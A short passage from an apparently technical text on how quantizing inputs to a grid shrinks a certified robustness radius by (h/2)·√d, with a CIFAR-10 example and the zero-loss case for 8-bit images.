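R − (h/2)·√d.

For a CIFAR-10 image and a step of 0.0001, the loss is less than 0.003. If the system accepts only 8-bit images and the grid contains all 256 brightness levels, every input is already on the grid, so the loss is zero.
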